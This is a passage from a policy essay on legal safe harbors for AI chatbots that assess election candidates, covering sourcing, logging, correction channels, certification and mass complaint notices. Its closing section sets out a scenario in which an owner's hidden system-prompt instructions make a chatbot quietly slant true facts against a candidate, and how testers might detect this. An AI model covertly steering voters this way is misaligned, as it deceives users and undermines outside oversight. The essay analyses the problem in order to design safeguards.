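A legislature could combine these ideas by protecting a provider's assessments if the provider takes no funding from candidates, applies the same criteria to all of them, dates its sources, logs versions and offers a way to request corrections.

The funding condition is necessary but misses a conflict of interest. Political money in the AI industry mostly goes from companies and their executives to campaigns, not the other way around. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that supports candidates who favor light regulation of AI. His funding doesn't show that anyone has changed ChatGPT's answers, but a provider should still disclose its own political spending and that of its owners and senior executives. The chatbot should also mention this spending when a user asks about a candidate who benefited from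 it.

The same-criteria condition should cover everyone on the ballot, but the provider should not have to choose the criteria. If a voter cares only about attendance, the chatbot can rank the candidates by attendance, as long as it looks for the same evidence about each of them. For a challenger who has never held office, the chatbot should say that no voting record exists rather than treat the gap as a perfect score or a zero.

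When sources are dated, a voter can notice that a claim about Vale's attendance comes from two years ago. An answer that the model writes from its training alone has no dated source. Such an answer could keep the protection if it included a warning about this, but only for its opinions, because a warning should not excuse an accusation of bribery.

Logs would record the answer, the model version and the system prompt. To protect voters' privacy, the provider could separate the answers from users' identities and delete the answers a few months after the election. It could also give each user a digitally signed copy of the answer, so that anyone could check that a screenshot was genuine without the provider having to keep a record of who had asked what.

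The correction channel should work the same way for a senator, her challenger and a private citizen. It should provide an answer within days. If a correction is refused, the person who complained should be able to ask a second employee to review the decision.

Certification is the hardest part. If a government agency decided who met the conditions, a president could threaten to withdraw a certificate instead of a contract. A private certifier might be safer, such as the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checkers under a code covering nonpartisanship, sources, funding, methods and corrections. But officials can pressure private raters too, as NewsGuard alleges the FTC did to it. An industry code has a different weakness, because providers that benefit from following it have a reason to keep its demands light. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) expects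 providers that sign and diligently follow the code of practice under the EU's AI Act to count on reduced liability.

The best solution is probably no certificate. A provider would publish a statement that it met the conditions, with the evidence, and a judge would examine the statement only if somebody sued. Universities, newspapers and rival companies could test the system, but none of them could take away its protection. The provider would be less certain in advance whether it was protected, so this approach would work best with early dismissal.

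### The four sentences under each rule

| Rule | "Missed 41 of 200 votes" | "Prosecutors investigated her for bribery" | "Among the least effective senators" | "Vote for her opponent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and correction | Stays, since it is true | Provider must act once Vale proves the mix-up | Stays | Stays |
| Protection for judgments with sources | Needs a dated source, and the hospital stay once she proves it | No protection | Protected if the facts behind it are there | Protected, but false reasons are not |
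| Early dismissal | Her suit ends early | Her suit survives if she can show an ignored complaint | Her suit ends early | Her suit ends early |
| Press exemption | No effect | No effect on a defamation suit | Rarely needed | Provider need not report the cost |
| Limits on officials | Her request to delete it becomes public | She may ask for a correction, without threats | A threat over it could bring a suit against her | A threat over it could bring a suit against her |

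### An incumbent who sends a thousand notices

Vale's lawyers have good reason to complain often. The law firm Benesch advises plaintiffs in AI cases to focus on repeated false outputs and on evidence that the company had notice of them and failed to correct them. Suppose Vale's lawyers send 1,000 notices in September. Of these, 600 object to opinions, 250 give no evidence, 140 concern the bribery claim in slightly different words, and ten identify other factual errors.

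Reviewing 1,000 notices at an hour each would take an employee 1,000 hours. If the law instead required every notice to include the prompt, the answer and the evidence, and let the provider group duplicates, sorting the notices at two minutes each would take about 33 hours. Checking the 11 distinct claims at an hour each would bring the total to about 44 hours, which even a small provider could manage.

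Receiving many notices should not prove that the provider knew what they all said, but it should still have to address the 11 valid claims, even if the other notices were worthless. A fair rule would start the deadline when the provider receives a complete notice, and allow more time if one person sends hundreds. The law could also make people pay damages for notices they knew were false, as American copyright law does for takedown requests. Vale's notices would appear in the public log, so voters could see that she had tried to suppress 600 opinions.

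The provider could still avoid trouble by refusing to discuss the politician at all, and the First Amendment would probably prevent a law from forcing it to discuss her. The safe harbor can at least not reward that refusal, by fully protecting a provider that removes just the false statement.

### A provider that quietly favors its owner's candidate

Suppose the provider's owner wants Vale to lose. The chatbot's system prompt includes instructions to stress her absences and mention her opponent's achievements first. Every claim the chatbot makes is true and has a dated source, no candidate has paid anything, and the correction channel works.

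Most of the rules above would protect this provider. Vale has no factual error to report, and a court would dismiss her suit early because ill will does not make an opinion unlawful. The press exemption would cover the recommendation as long as no campaign was involved. Only the same-criteria condition would deny the provider protection, and outsiders cannot check whether it was met because they cannot see the system prompt.

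Testers can look for bias in a chatbot by swapping the candidates' names on matched records, but detecting a slight bias takes a large test. If the favored candidate gets the better answer 55% of the time, the result is only one standard deviation from even with 100 pairs, but four with 1,600. Testers would also need to check which facts the chatbot leaves out about the real candidates. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) addresses the related problem of making voting advice applications harder to manipulate.

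Purnell argues that the government should have no role here, because a company has a First Amendment right to build a biased model and customers can go elsewhere. That is a good argument about openly partisan chatbots, but it fails when the company hides the bias, since customers won't leave over a bias they don't know about. A provider that falsely declares that it uses the same criteria for everyone should lose the safe harbor and face an ordinary false advertising claim.

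Losing the safe harbor might not hurt the provider much in the United States, where Vale still could not win a suit over true facts or an opinion. The provider would have to report its recommendations as campaign spending, and a court could make it correct the false declaration. The owner could then keep opposing her openly, as a newspaper's owner can.
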